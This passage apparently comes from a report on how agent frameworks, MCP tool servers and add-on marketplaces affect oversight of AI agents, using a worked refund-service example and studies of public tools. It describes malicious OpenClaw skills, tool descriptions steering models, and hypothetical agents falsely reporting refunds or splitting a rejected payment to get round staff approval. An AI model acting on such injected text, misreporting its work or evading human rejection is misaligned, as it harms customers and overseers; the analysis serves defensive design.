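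Concentration like this could help oversight. Frameworks come with defaults, the settings that apply unless a developer changes them, and these might determine whether an agent asks for approval before deleting a file or how long its trace is kept. The new Microsoft extension, for instance, keeps agent histories within a limit measured in bytes, and Dresher lists this among its main design decisions. A few maintainers who chose safer defaults could improve many systems, including some whose developers had never thought about the setting, though a careless default would spread just as widely.

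The main reason to doubt that this would reach most agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Of the 20 teams they interviewed with agents in full or trial use, 17 had written their own code and called the model directly. These teams wanted to fit agents into company systems that a framework couldn't accommodate, or found the basic loop easy to write themselves. Some worked under security rules that banned certain outside libraries. Pan and colleagues also mention two teams that switched from a framework such as CrewAI to their own code for production.

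In a survey by the same researchers, 61% of people with agents in full or trial use said they used a framework, and 25% named LangChain or LangGraph. The samples may explain much of the difference from the interviews, which began with large technology companies in the researchers' own network, while the survey went out mainly through agent events, an online course and social media. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as estimates of how common each practice is. If the survey is roughly right, though, a new default in LangChain would reach at most about a quarter of deployed agents, far fewer than its lead on GitHub suggests. Teams that write their own code have no shared maintainer who could make changes for them.

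Even framework users get a new default only when they install the new version, which can be a slow process. Thousands of public projects, for example, depended on AutoGen a few months before Microsoft stopped developing it. Those projects can keep running the old code indefinitely, but they won't get the safeguards that Microsoft adds to the new framework unless their developers switch. Microsoft supplies assistants that analyse existing code and draw up a migration plan, but switching is voluntary.

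Developers can also copy open-source code and change it. Microsoft's Agent Framework has an MIT licence, which lets anyone do this without telling the company, so a team can delete an approval step it finds annoying. By July 2025, GitHub users had made 19,600 public copies of LangChain and 7,800 of AutoGen. Zhang and colleagues add that companies often keep private copies, which outsiders can't see.

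In late November 2026, Microsoft's repository for Agent Framework became temporarily unavailable. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, apologised for the disruption and called it a necessary precaution. Taking a repository offline delays developers who need to download the code from it, but it doesn't stop agents that run on copies already installed elsewhere.

OpenAI had much more control over Agent Builder because it ran on OpenAI's servers. The company could give users about 180 days' notice and then close the tool for everyone on the same date. Users who exported their agents as code could continue elsewhere, although Infobae reports that one developer warned they would have to reconnect outside services and test the agents again. A hosted service lets its operator see who its customers are and shut the service down, but it also makes those customers dependent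 on one company's product decisions.

LangChain claims more than a billion cumulative downloads, according to Observer, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents are running, since one team's automated tests may download the same package thousands of times. No public register links frameworks to the systems built with them. If the maintainers of an open framework such as LangChain discovered a dangerous default setting, they could publish a warning and a corrected version, but they couldn't contact every deployer or check who had installed the fix.

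## How a framework assembles an agent system

Each time an agent calls its model, the framework assembles the model's input text from stored messages, instructions, tool descriptions and results from outside programs. A developer who writes one of these parts may never see the finished text. In an invented example, an online shop builds a refund service with OpenAI's open-source Agents SDK. The service's intake, policy and payment agents use the same hosted model and share a stored conversation history. Two outside MCP servers supply the order records and make the payments.

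### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that her £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and attaches a photo. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the SDK first loads her earlier messages from the session (the stored conversation). It then adds the intake agent's instructions and a description of each tool the agent can use. These descriptions can be long. Wang and colleagues found complaints about prompts of roughly 11,700 tokens (words or pieces of words), 40% of which were MCP instructions.

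The tool list also includes handoffs, which the developer never wrote as tools. A handoff passes the conversation to another agent, and OpenAI's code presents it to the model as a tool with a name and a description. Docker's agent software also enables a handoff tool when a configuration file names an agent that could take over. The intake agent's model can now request the order record, hand the case over, or reply with a question, which ends the run until the customer answers.

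Suppose the model requests the order record. The SDK calls the orders server, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The record contains the price and delivery date, and may include a courier's note, which would put an outsider's words in the same context as the shop's instructions. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* explains that since version 0.8.0, if the server fails, the default can show the model an error message instead of stopping the run. The model might then try again or continue without the record.

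Next, the intake agent hands over to the policy agent, which by default receives the entire conversation. Version 0.6.0 of the SDK packed that history into a single message, and version 0.7.0 went back to passing on the original messages. A shop that installed both updates would have twice changed what its policy agent received without editing its own code. The policy agent applies the shop's rules and writes that the customer should get £40. This approval is only text in the context, and the SDK doesn't tie the payment tool to it. The payment agent could therefore refund £400, or pay after a refusal, unless the developer writes a check in ordinary code.

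The payment agent then proposes a £40 refund. If the developer requires approval for this tool, the run pauses until a staff member decides. If they reject the refund, the SDK adds a message about the rejection to the context and calls the model again, so the run continues. In OpenAI's example message, the model is told to "ask for confirmation or propose a safer alternative". The model could then propose a voucher, or the same refund split into two smaller payments.

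The run ends when the model produces text of the expected type and no tool call. This rule checks only the form of the output, so "Your refund is on its way" satisfies it even if the payments server has not moved any money. The SDK then saves the new messages to the session, so a false statement would become part of the context for the customer's next request.

### What the code reveals

The shop's code shows a reviewer the agents, their instructions and their tools, but it leaves open a very large number of paths. Suppose that at each step the model has five possible moves besides finishing. It can look up the order, check the delivery, read the refund rules, hand over to another agent or request a payment. The number of possible eight-step sequences is

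$$5^8 = 390{,}625$$

With ten steps, the number is almost 9.8 million. In these counts, a £40 payment and a £400 payment are the same move, as are moves that differ only in wording.

Most of these sequences are silly, and a good model would rarely produce them. But the code doesn't show how rare they are. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, the probability that the model makes a particular series of eight choices, given what the tools return along the way, is

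$$\prod_{t=1}^{8} \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ belongs to a model on the provider's servers. The contexts $c_t$ include customer messages and order records that don't exist yet when the reviewer reads the code. The model named in an agent's definition may not be the one that runs, because the SDK has a setting that overrides it for a whole run.

Code is much better evidence of what a system cannot do. If every payment has to pass through an ordinary function that blocks any amount above the price and any second refund, those limits hold for all 390,625 sequences, and a reviewer can check them without predicting any of the sequences. Instructing the model never to pay more than the price only makes overpayment less likely.

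### Six ways to organise the agents

Handing a conversation from agent to agent is one way to organise the refund service. The main alternatives differ in what determines the next step, which affects how much a reviewer can learn before a run.

| Pattern | What determines the next step | The refund service in this form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The developer's code | Intake, policy and payment always run in that order | LangChain's original chains |
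| Graph with state | Code or model output, along routes in the graph | Policy can return a case to intake for a missing receipt | LangGraph |
| Conversation | The messages that agents exchange | The three agents discuss the case until one proposes a refund | AutoGen |
| Assigned roles | Roles and a set of tasks | An "assessor" reviews the case and a "cashier" pays | CrewAI |
| Handover | The agent currently in charge | Intake passes the conversation to policy and drops out | OpenAI's Agents SDK |
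| Lead agent with helpers | The lead agent, during the run | A lead agent starts one helper for each item in a large order | LangGraph, OpenAI's multi-agent mode |

Unlike a fixed chain, a LangGraph workflow can go back for a missing receipt. LangChain's *Graph API overview* says developers can build "sequences, branches, and loops", contradicting Wang and colleagues, who describe LangGraph workflows as directed acyclic graphs, in which no route leads back to an earlier step. This matters for oversight because no route through an acyclic graph of three agents is longer than three steps, but if the policy agent can send cases back to intake, the two can pass a case back and forth until something else stops them. SynapseKit's *Cycles* describes a more cautious default in a smaller framework, which rejects loops in a graph's fixed routes unless the developer explicitly allows them.

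A LangGraph graph consists of nodes, which are functions that do the work, and edges, which determine what runs next. All nodes read and update a shared state. By default, a new value replaces the old one, so if one node records a refund of £40 and a later one records £400, the current state holds only £400. A node can also trigger two routes when the developer intended only one. Suppose a developer adds a fixed edge from the policy node to the payment node and also lets the policy node send refused cases to a node that writes a rejection letter. LangChain warns that the fixed edge still runs, so the customer could receive both a rejection and a refund.

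Wang and colleagues found that agents in shared conversations, the pattern AutoGen uses, often send duplicate replies or keep passing on irrelevant material after the task is over. CrewAI assigns roles to its agents, which makes its plan easier to read. But a role is mainly a description given to the model, so calling one agent "cashier" doesn't stop the others from paying refunds if they have the same tool.

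OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between handing over to a specialist and calling it as a tool on which agent should be responsible for the final answer. After a handover, the specialist replies to the customer directly. A lead agent that calls specialists as tools keeps control of the reply, so it can compare the payment agent's result with the policy decision before it answers.

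A lead agent may also set the number of helpers. LangGraph can run the same node once for each item on a list, even if the list's length is not known until the run. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a trial feature, introduced in July 2026, that lets a model delegate work to subagents within a single request. A shop that used it might have no code of its own showing a reviewer how the helpers divide the work.

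Developers also combine frameworks. One common combination uses AutoGen for the agents' conversation and LangChain to connect it to models from different companies. Wang and colleagues call such combinations the dominant approach, because 96% of the most-starred quarter of their 1,575 projects used two or more frameworks. This seems inconsistent with their other counts. A quarter of the projects is about 394, and if 96% of those used at least two frameworks each, there would be at least 756 uses. But the paper reports only 199 uses of the ten leading frameworks across all 1,575 projects. The 96% may describe a smaller group, such as projects that listed any framework, or be based on a looser definition of a framework.

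### Defaults that matter for oversight

Step limits are the simplest safeguard against endless loops. LangGraph stops a run after 25 "super-steps" by default. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, so twelve parallel nodes count as one step. The limit therefore caps the number of rounds but not the number of payments made in them. Tessl's copy of the reference for OpenAI's Agents SDK gives a default of 10 turns, and Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers cap the number of tool-use turns.

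Developers can raise these limits without finding out why a run reached them. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, a post on LangChain's forum, UK59 asked how to get past the limit of 25, and another user supplied code that raised it to 50. LangChain's troubleshooting page advises developers to look for an unintended loop, but its example for complex graphs sets the limit at 1,000. Stopping a run can also leave a task half finished. The forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* describes runs that hit the limit partway through, with no way to retrieve the last tool result. The refund service could send the money and then stop before replying to the customer.

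Retrying a failed step can repeat a payment. LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* lists retries as an option that developers add to a node. LangGraph retries a node by running its whole function again from the start, including any refund request the function made before it failed. LangChain recommends precautions such as an idempotency key, a label that lets the payments server recognise a repeated request. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes a plug-in that adds further retries around LangGraph's nodes. If Temporal runs a node up to three times and LangGraph makes up to three attempts each time, the payments server could receive nine requests for one refund.

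The basic loop of OpenAI's SDK runs the model's tool calls without human approval unless the developer has set up a check. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's hosted Agents API has also had an optional "auto_review" setting, in which a model approves or denies supported requests. A log entry showing an approved refund may therefore not mean that a person looked at it. Human approval has a different weakness in LangGraph, because a paused run resumes with the saved data but uses whatever version of the graph the developer has since installed. If an agent requests a refund on Friday and a manager approves it on Tuesday, code installed on Monday might carry it out.

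In OpenAI's SDK, an agent that another agent calls as a tool can inherit the settings for the whole run, including the model, automatic checks and tracing. It doesn't inherit permission to use the calling agent's tools, because each agent has its own tool list. But according to OpenAI, the SDK runs inside the developer's application. Unless the shop isolates the agents or gives them separate credentials, a tool that runs there has the application's access to customer files and payment keys, whichever agent called it. In the hosted Agents API, a developer can replace the tool list during a session, and changes to MCP servers take effect at the next model call, so an inspection at the start of a session may miss tools added later.

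Frameworks and hosted services may shorten the context to save space. Since the same October update, the hosted Agents API has compacted long contexts in the background by default. Developers who use the SDK can write their own filter, and OpenAI's example keeps only the instructions and the last five items. In a longer refund case, such a filter could remove the order record before the payment agent chooses an amount. Wang and colleagues also found that some frameworks keep temporary history only in the computer's working memory, so a restart erases it.

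The model can change even if the shop's code stays the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers rerun their evaluations. If the refund service used GPT-6 Sol, its judgement of the cracked lid could have changed that day. Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

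OpenAI announced these changes, so they are silent only in that the customer's code stays the same. Frameworks can also change the default model. Agno's *Default model IDs refreshed across providers* (2026) announces that agents built with Agno will run on newer models unless their developers have specified one. Specifying an exact model prevents this, but it may not prevent a provider from fixing the service behind that model's name.

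### What developers complain about

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on which problems developers run into. They collected 8,710 discussions from 1,575 GitHub projects related to agents. GPT-4 summarised each discussion in one sentence, and the researchers used the summaries to sort the problems, reviewing 500 of them by hand. The paper gives two sets of figures:

| Problem | Introduction | Results section |
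|---|---|---|
| Ending a task properly | 25.6% | 21.63% |
| Tools and outside services | 14% | 25.61% |
| Memory and speed | 25% | 16.03% |
| Version conflicts | over 23% | 23.53% |

The 25.6% in the introduction may be in the wrong row, because the results section gives almost the same figure for tools. If so, tools caused the most complaints, and problems with ending a task accounted for a little over a fifth. Only the figure for version conflicts is consistent between the two sections, and neither set of figures supports a precise ranking.

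About 8% of cases involved tools or agents that kept calling each other until the system reached an iteration limit. Most of these loops (72%) were between an agent and an outside tool. This suggests that developers should test what happens when a tool repeatedly returns an error, as well as whether each agent can complete its own task.

Version conflicts arise because frameworks depend on many other packages that change at different times. AutoGen 0.4 had a design incompatible with version 0.2, and LangChain's move to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data, caused large-scale build failures. Maintainers can reduce such disruption. In September 2025, Pydantic promised in its *Upgrade Guide* that its agent framework, Pydantic AI, would make no changes that break users' code before version 2, and that version 1 would receive security fixes for at least six months after version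 2's release.

These percentages are shares of the problems that people discussed, so they don't show how often agents fail. They probably overrepresent problems that are easy to notice. A developer will post about a program that won't start, but may never discover that an agent refunded the wrong amount.

### Whether most agents need a framework

The case against frameworks is that the basic loop is short. One agent with access to both servers could handle the refund service with something like this:

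```
context = [instructions, customer_message]
for step in range(10):
    output = model(context)
    if output.is_text:
        reply(output)
        break
    if output.is_refund:
        check_amount_and_duplicates(output)
        ask_staff(output)
    context += [output, run_tool(output)]
```

The two functions in the middle stop the run if the amount is wrong, the customer already has a refund or a staff member refuses. The shop's refund rules concern dates and prices, so ordinary code can apply most of them without a policy agent. A reviewer can see the step limit and the approval check on one page. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked this way. In discussions that Wang and colleagues studied, about 42% of developers said LangChain's nested layers slowed them down when they had unusual requirements. One complained of going through seven layers of code to make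 a single change.

OpenAI, which publishes a framework, also advises developers to start small and use one agent whenever they can, because splitting the work too early creates more prompts, traces and approval points without necessarily improving the result. Its *Quickstart* tells beginners to get one loop working and then add capabilities gradually. This advice is aimed at unnecessary agents more than at frameworks, but following it removes one common reason for adopting a framework.

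Defenders of frameworks can reply that the short loop leaves out the difficult parts. It loses its progress if the program restarts, and it saves no trace of the run. If an employee takes two days to approve a refund, the program has to stay open the whole time. A framework can save state and pause runs with code that many other teams have already used. OpenAI's SDK includes tracing, and LangGraph checks a graph for structural errors, such as disconnected nodes, before running it.

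Shared components also give outside monitoring software a standard place to connect. Kitaru, a tool from ZenML, records LangGraph's model and tool calls through callbacks, which are signals LangGraph sends as it runs. It records both the model the program requested and the model that responded, so it can reveal some model changes. The same connection works for other systems built on LangGraph, whereas a hand-written loop would need its own. But Kitaru doesn't create separate records for ordinary function calls that send no callback. If the refund service contacted its payment provider through such a call, the log could be missing the most important step.

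The claim that shared parts are better tested has less support. Many users find more bugs than one team would, but the version conflicts show that shared parts also introduce problems. Wang and colleagues didn't compare framework projects with similar hand-written ones, so their figures can't show which fail more often. For a small refund service with quick decisions, the short loop is probably easier to oversee. If refunds may wait days for approval, the shop has more reason to use a framework, but it should still put the limit on payments in its own code.

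## Tools and add-ons that agents take from outside

The refund service relied on two MCP servers that other companies wrote. Whoever writes such a server can influence an agent through code that runs when the agent calls a tool, and through text that enters the model's context, sometimes before the agent calls any tool. Public MCP servers have multiplied since late 2024, and many have weak security. In early 2026, the add-on marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent, offered hundreds of malicious packages.

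### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Until then, developers usually wrote a separate connection for each outside service. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, describe the two sides of an MCP connection as a host, which is the application that contains the model, and one or more servers. A tool call goes through five steps:

1. The host connects to a server that the user or developer has chosen.
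2. The host asks which tools the server offers, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
3. The host adds these descriptions to the model's context.
4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, and the host sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the context.

The first step became simpler in July 2026. Hosts and servers no longer need an opening exchange, because every request now carries the information the server needs (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Hosts can also keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server suggests. This saves time, but the model may then use an outdated list.

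The third step is where a stranger's words first reach the model. If $s$ stands for the developer's instructions, $d_1$ to $d_n$ for the descriptions of $n$ tools, and $u$ for the user's request, the model chooses its first action from

$$a_0 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\ d_1,\ d_2,\ \dots,\ d_n,\ u)$$

Every tool description can affect which tool the model picks, even if the model never calls the tool described. For example, a courier company could describe its delivery tool as the most reliable one available, which might lead the model to pick it more often.

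Tool results bring in text from even more people. An honest company may run a search tool that returns web pages written by anyone, so trusting the server is not a reason to trust what it returns. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, discusses labels that servers can attach to their tools, including one for tools that only read data and one for tools that deal with the outside world. It advises treating anything that counts as external for a given tool as potentially untrusted. If a tool has no labels, hosts should assume that it can change things.

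But the server's author writes the labels, and a dishonest author could mark a destructive tool as read-only. The March 2025 specification, in a copy hosted by Glama (2025), therefore tells hosts to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server, and requires them to get the user's consent before calling any tool. The later section on tools from Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that a person "should" always be able to refuse a call, a word that allows exceptions in technical standards. The July 2026 specification leaves the design of the user's controls to each application.

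The July 2026 version gives servers a better way to request confirmation. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the host then repeats the call with that input attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. But the host supplies the input, so the server has to rely on the host to have asked a person.

### From tools to other agents

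Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for connecting agents to each other. An agent publishes an agent card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents can read to send that agent tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives the example of Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside other apps.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* presents it as an advantage that companies can connect their agents without revealing how the agents work. The company that delegates a task may then record the answer but not the steps behind it, as with the medical agent that answers a general chatbot's question. The missing steps may include which MCP tools the other agent used and whose text influenced it.

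The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced MCP as one of its founding projects on 9 December 2025. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), common protocols spare companies from building each connection themselves and could make it easier to change suppliers. Neutral governance also stops any one company from rewriting the standards to suit itself. However, anyone can publish a server that follows MCP, and hosting the standard doesn't make the foundation responsible for what those servers do.

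### What 177,436 public tools can do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, March 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the tools available to agents. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The study draws on GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked 73,338 possible servers and removed entries such as documentation and unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

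The same model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model in 81% of cases.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
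| Perception | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of all published tools only read data, but tools that take actions account for most downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Tools that control a web browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase.

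The starting figure of 27% is fragile because it is based on few downloads. MCP had only just come out, and even in January 2025 there were about 80,000 downloads, compared with about 14 million in February 2026. Action tools made up about 65% of downloads over the whole period, so most of the rise probably happened while few people used MCP.

The way Stein assigns downloads to tools also affects the result. Download records show which server someone installed but not which of its tools the agent used, so the study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If server $i$ has $D_i$ downloads and $n_i$ tools, of which $m_i$ are action tools, the action share is

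$$\frac{\sum_i D_i\, m_i}{\sum_i D_i\, n_i}$$

If a server has one tool that reads files and nine that edit them, installing it adds one perception use and nine action uses, even if the agent only ever reads. Servers with many tools also count for more than servers with few. The study collected each server's tool list only once, so the trend reflects changes in which servers people choose but does not capture tools that existing servers added or dropped.

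Downloads are also a poor measure of how much agents use their tools. An agent may call a tool thousands of times after a single installation, or never. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Those figures leave out servers that run on someone else's computers, the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT, and the private tools that companies build for themselves, which may include the most consequential ones. Developers probably now install more tools that can act, but the 65% doesn't mean that 65% of agents' calls change things.

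Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. In Smithery's own usage records, which include remotely run servers, the IT share is 80%, so the downloads probably overrepresent developers. Tools for business, finance and customer service make up 18% of the total. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance has more high-stakes action tools than expected from the general pattern.

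Agents increasingly help write the tools that other agents use. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for labels that coding agents leave in a project's history, for their settings files, and for mentions of their names. One sign was enough to count a server, so a server in the 62% may have had anything from one AI-written change to a codebase written entirely by AI. The method misses AI help that leaves none of these signs, so part of the rise may come from developers switching to coding agents that sign their work automatically.

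### Counting payment tools

Stein's project was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, and it included a trial for the UK's financial authorities. Regulators wanted early warning if agents started to move money in ways that are hard to supervise or reverse. A language model rated each server on a five-point scale:

- 0: no payment functions.
- 1: shows information, such as past payments.
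- 2: creates a payment request or link, but doesn't pay.
- 3: pays through another company, such as PayPal.
- 4: pays directly, for example in cryptocurrency.

The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency. Human experts agreed with the model's payment ratings 83% of the time. Stein describes these servers as able to carry out payments, but the chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which might include some that only display information.

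Nobody in the trial observed agents' transactions. The authorities could see that payment tools existed and how often people downloaded some of them, but not who used them or how much money moved. The growth is also less striking beside the growth of MCP as a whole:

$$\frac{1{,}578}{47} \approx 34 \qquad\qquad \frac{177{,}436}{4{,}888} \approx 36$$

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the number of all public tools grew 36-fold over the same months. The comparison is rough because it sets servers against tools, but it gives no sign that payments grew faster than tools overall.

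The trial's main advantage was that it could detect new uses early and cheaply. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a similar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator who notices a new kind of payment tool can ask companies about it before they would mention it in a routine survey. Stein recommends starting with tool counts, then conducting interviews and requesting usage data.

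This approach works less well with general-purpose tools. An agent with a browser can pay on any website that accepts its user's card, but its tool would be counted only as a browser. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study. Stein also warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them.

### Security weaknesses in public servers

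Kumar and colleagues examined 222 MCP servers written in Python. All had more than 100 stars on GitHub and had been updated since the start of 2025. They used programs that search code for known kinds of mistakes, and found at least one mistake in 191 servers, or 86%.

Five kinds of mistake accounted for about three-quarters of the 15,962 findings. The most common, at 30.4%, was missing authorisation, where the code doesn't check whether the requester is allowed to do what they ask. The next two were exposure of sensitive information (15.9%) and missing authentication (15.3%), where the code doesn't check who is asking. These are old problems in web software. They may matter more with an agent, because the agent decides as it runs which tools to call and what to send them, and a server often has access to files, passwords and other services.

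The 86% is the share of servers with suspicious code, so it doesn't show how many an attacker could break into. Kumar and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. Some servers run only on their owner's laptop and may not need a login, but a scanner can still flag the missing check. The sample also excludes servers in other languages and those with 100 stars or fewer.

The risk ratings need even more care. Kumar and colleagues place 65.9% of the 191 flagged servers in their "High" or "Very High" bands. They first give each server a raw score $R$, based on the number of findings and on general ratings of how serious each kind of mistake tends to be. They then rescale it:

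$$\text{final score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln R - \ln R_{\min}}{\ln R_{\max} - \ln R_{\min}}$$

Scores above 60 count as "High" and those above 80 as "Very High". Because $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same group of servers, the bands only compare these servers with each other. Adding one much worse server to the sample would move the others down the scale without making them any safer.

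Kumar and colleagues also argue that weaknesses combine into chains, because 87% of servers with mistakes in their tools also had mistakes in the protocol layer. However, 154 of the 191 flagged servers (81%) had missing authorisation, which is a protocol-layer mistake. At least 81% of all flagged servers therefore had a protocol mistake, so the 87% is weak evidence that the two kinds of mistake are linked.

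The researchers reported their findings to the projects, but some lacked the standard file that explains how to report a security problem. Without it, someone who finds a flaw may have no private way to tell the maintainer.

### OpenClaw's marketplace

Malicious code is a different problem from careless code. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under another name in November 2025, and it became very popular in late January 2026. Users can extend it with "skills", which are packages of plain-language instructions that may also contain code. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace that at first let anyone publish if their GitHub account was at least a week old.

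At the start of February 2026, Koi Security, a company that studies software add-ons, reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign to steal users' data. A few days later, another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, and its staff confirmed 76 as malicious. That is about 2%, compared with Koi's 12%. The difference may come from Snyk's wider sample, stricter confirmation or the removal of malicious skills between the two scans. Neither company could say how many people had installed the malicious skills.

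OpenClaw's maintainers added a way for users to report skills, and its marketplace, ClawHub, hid any skill that received more than three reports. On 7 February they announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill. ClawHub would block any skill flagged as malicious and rescan the rest daily. The maintainers acknowledged that scanning wouldn't catch everything. Scanners are good at recognising known malware, but a skill can also do harm through ordinary sentences that tell the agent to do something its user wouldn't want.

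Moltbook, a social network where agents posted and replied to each other, appeared in the same weeks. Many of the agents ran OpenClaw. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that outsiders could access Moltbook's database, which exposed about 1.5 million of the agents' login keys. The operators fixed this within hours of hearing from Wiz. Until then, an outsider could have changed posts that other people's agents would read. The database also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, so the number of agents was a poor guide to how many people used the site.

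### What the proposed remedies would prevent

Software developers faced malicious packages long before agents existed, and most of the proposed remedies come from that experience. One is the digital signature, which lets a host check who published a package and whether anyone has changed it since. The latest version of A2A, from March 2026, uses them for agent cards. Signatures protect users from someone who replaces a genuine server with an altered copy, but they don't show that the publisher is honest or careful. The people behind the malicious skills on ClawHub published them as their own, so their signatures would have been valid. A signature on a downloaded package also doesn't cover software that runs on the publisher's computers, which the publisher can change at any time.

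Vetted registries screen publishers directly by admitting only servers that someone has reviewed. Stein's data offer some support for this approach, because servers from registered companies accounted for only 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. Checking a fairly small number of publishers would therefore cover more than half of downloads. Reviewing all 19,388 servers would be much harder. At one working day each, it would take one person about 88 years, not counting updates, and AI help is making new servers faster to write.

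Users may also ignore a small registry, and in February 2026 the official MCP registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery. A tool from a reputable publisher can still do harm. For example, an agent that uses Microsoft's official browser server can act on almost any website.

A list of components records every server, package and version that an agent uses. It doesn't prevent an attack, but when Koi published its findings, a company with such a list could have searched it for the malicious skills instead of inspecting every employee's computer. For agents, the list should also include the exact text of each tool description, because changing that text can change what the model does even when the code stays the same. The host could then ask for approval again whenever a description changed. MCP lets servers announce changes to their tool lists, but a dishonest operator could skip the announcement,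 so the host needs to compare the current text with the recorded text.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when the other checks fail. If the refund service's orders server has a key that can only read orders, a flaw in that server can't let anyone send money. The July 2026 version of MCP makes some limits easier to enforce, because each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a separate header. A company can route all such requests through a gateway program that blocks tools by name. But the name doesn't include the refund amount, so the gateway would still have to read the amount or leave that check to the payments server.

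Another approach is to package software with its permissions. Agentic AI Foundation describes a Docker specification that does this for agents running in isolated environments called containers. A reviewer could then see in one place what the software contains and what it may access.

The evidence favours starting with permissions, because they don't depend on anyone recognising a bad add-on in advance. But neither Stein nor Kumar and colleagues tested whether any of these remedies reduces harm, and permissions make agents less useful, a drawback the other remedies mostly avoid. Many people installed OpenClaw because it could reach their files, messages and accounts. An agent that can read only one folder and has to ask before sending anything is safer, but it does less of what they wanted. General-purpose tools make the choice harder, since permission to use a browser covers nearly everything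 a person can do online, and frequent requests for approval soon become tiresome. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate only consequential actions, such as large transfers and legal registrations, whichever tool the agent uses.

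## Why a combined system can fail when its parts work

A refund service can get refunds wrong even if every tool in it is safe and every agent passes its own tests. Small error rates add up over several steps, and agents act on each other's mistakes.

Suppose a refund takes five steps: reading the complaint, finding the order, applying the rules, setting the amount and making the payment. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the refund is right only if all five succeed. The service then gets about 77% of refunds right:

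$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

A checker after each step can help a lot. If it catches and repairs 80% of errors, each step's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the service gets 95% of refunds right. A checker that shares the agents' blind spots might catch only 20% of errors. That leaves an error rate of 4% per step and raises the total only to 82%:

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951 \qquad\qquad 0.96^5 \approx 0.815$$

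These figures assume that the checker never introduces errors into correct work. If it wrongly changes 2% of correct steps, the service reaches only 86% with the good checker. With the weak one it falls to 74%, which is worse than having no checker.

Real steps are rarely independent. A hard case, such as a blurred photo, may defeat several steps at once. In a chain this does less damage than it might seem, because the errors pile up in fewer refunds. If all five steps failed on exactly the same cases, the service would succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same case, it would succeed 75% of the time:

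$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 \;=\; 0.75 \;\le\; P(\text{all five succeed}) \;\le\; 0.95$$

These limits hold however the steps' errors depend on one another, provided each step is 95% reliable inside the service. If the service gets far fewer than 75% of refunds right, some steps must be less reliable there than they were in tests. A developer may have tested the payment agent on complete, accurate records, but in the service it receives whatever the policy agent wrote. If this lowers every step's reliability to 90%, the service gets only 59% of refunds right.

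The calculation also assumes that a single uncorrected error ruins the refund. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the same assumption in a theorem about agents that work on separate subtasks. The theorem shows that a system of $n$ agents fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent alone. In the refund example, five steps without a checker fail about 4.5 times as often as one step.

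### How sound parts produce a bad result

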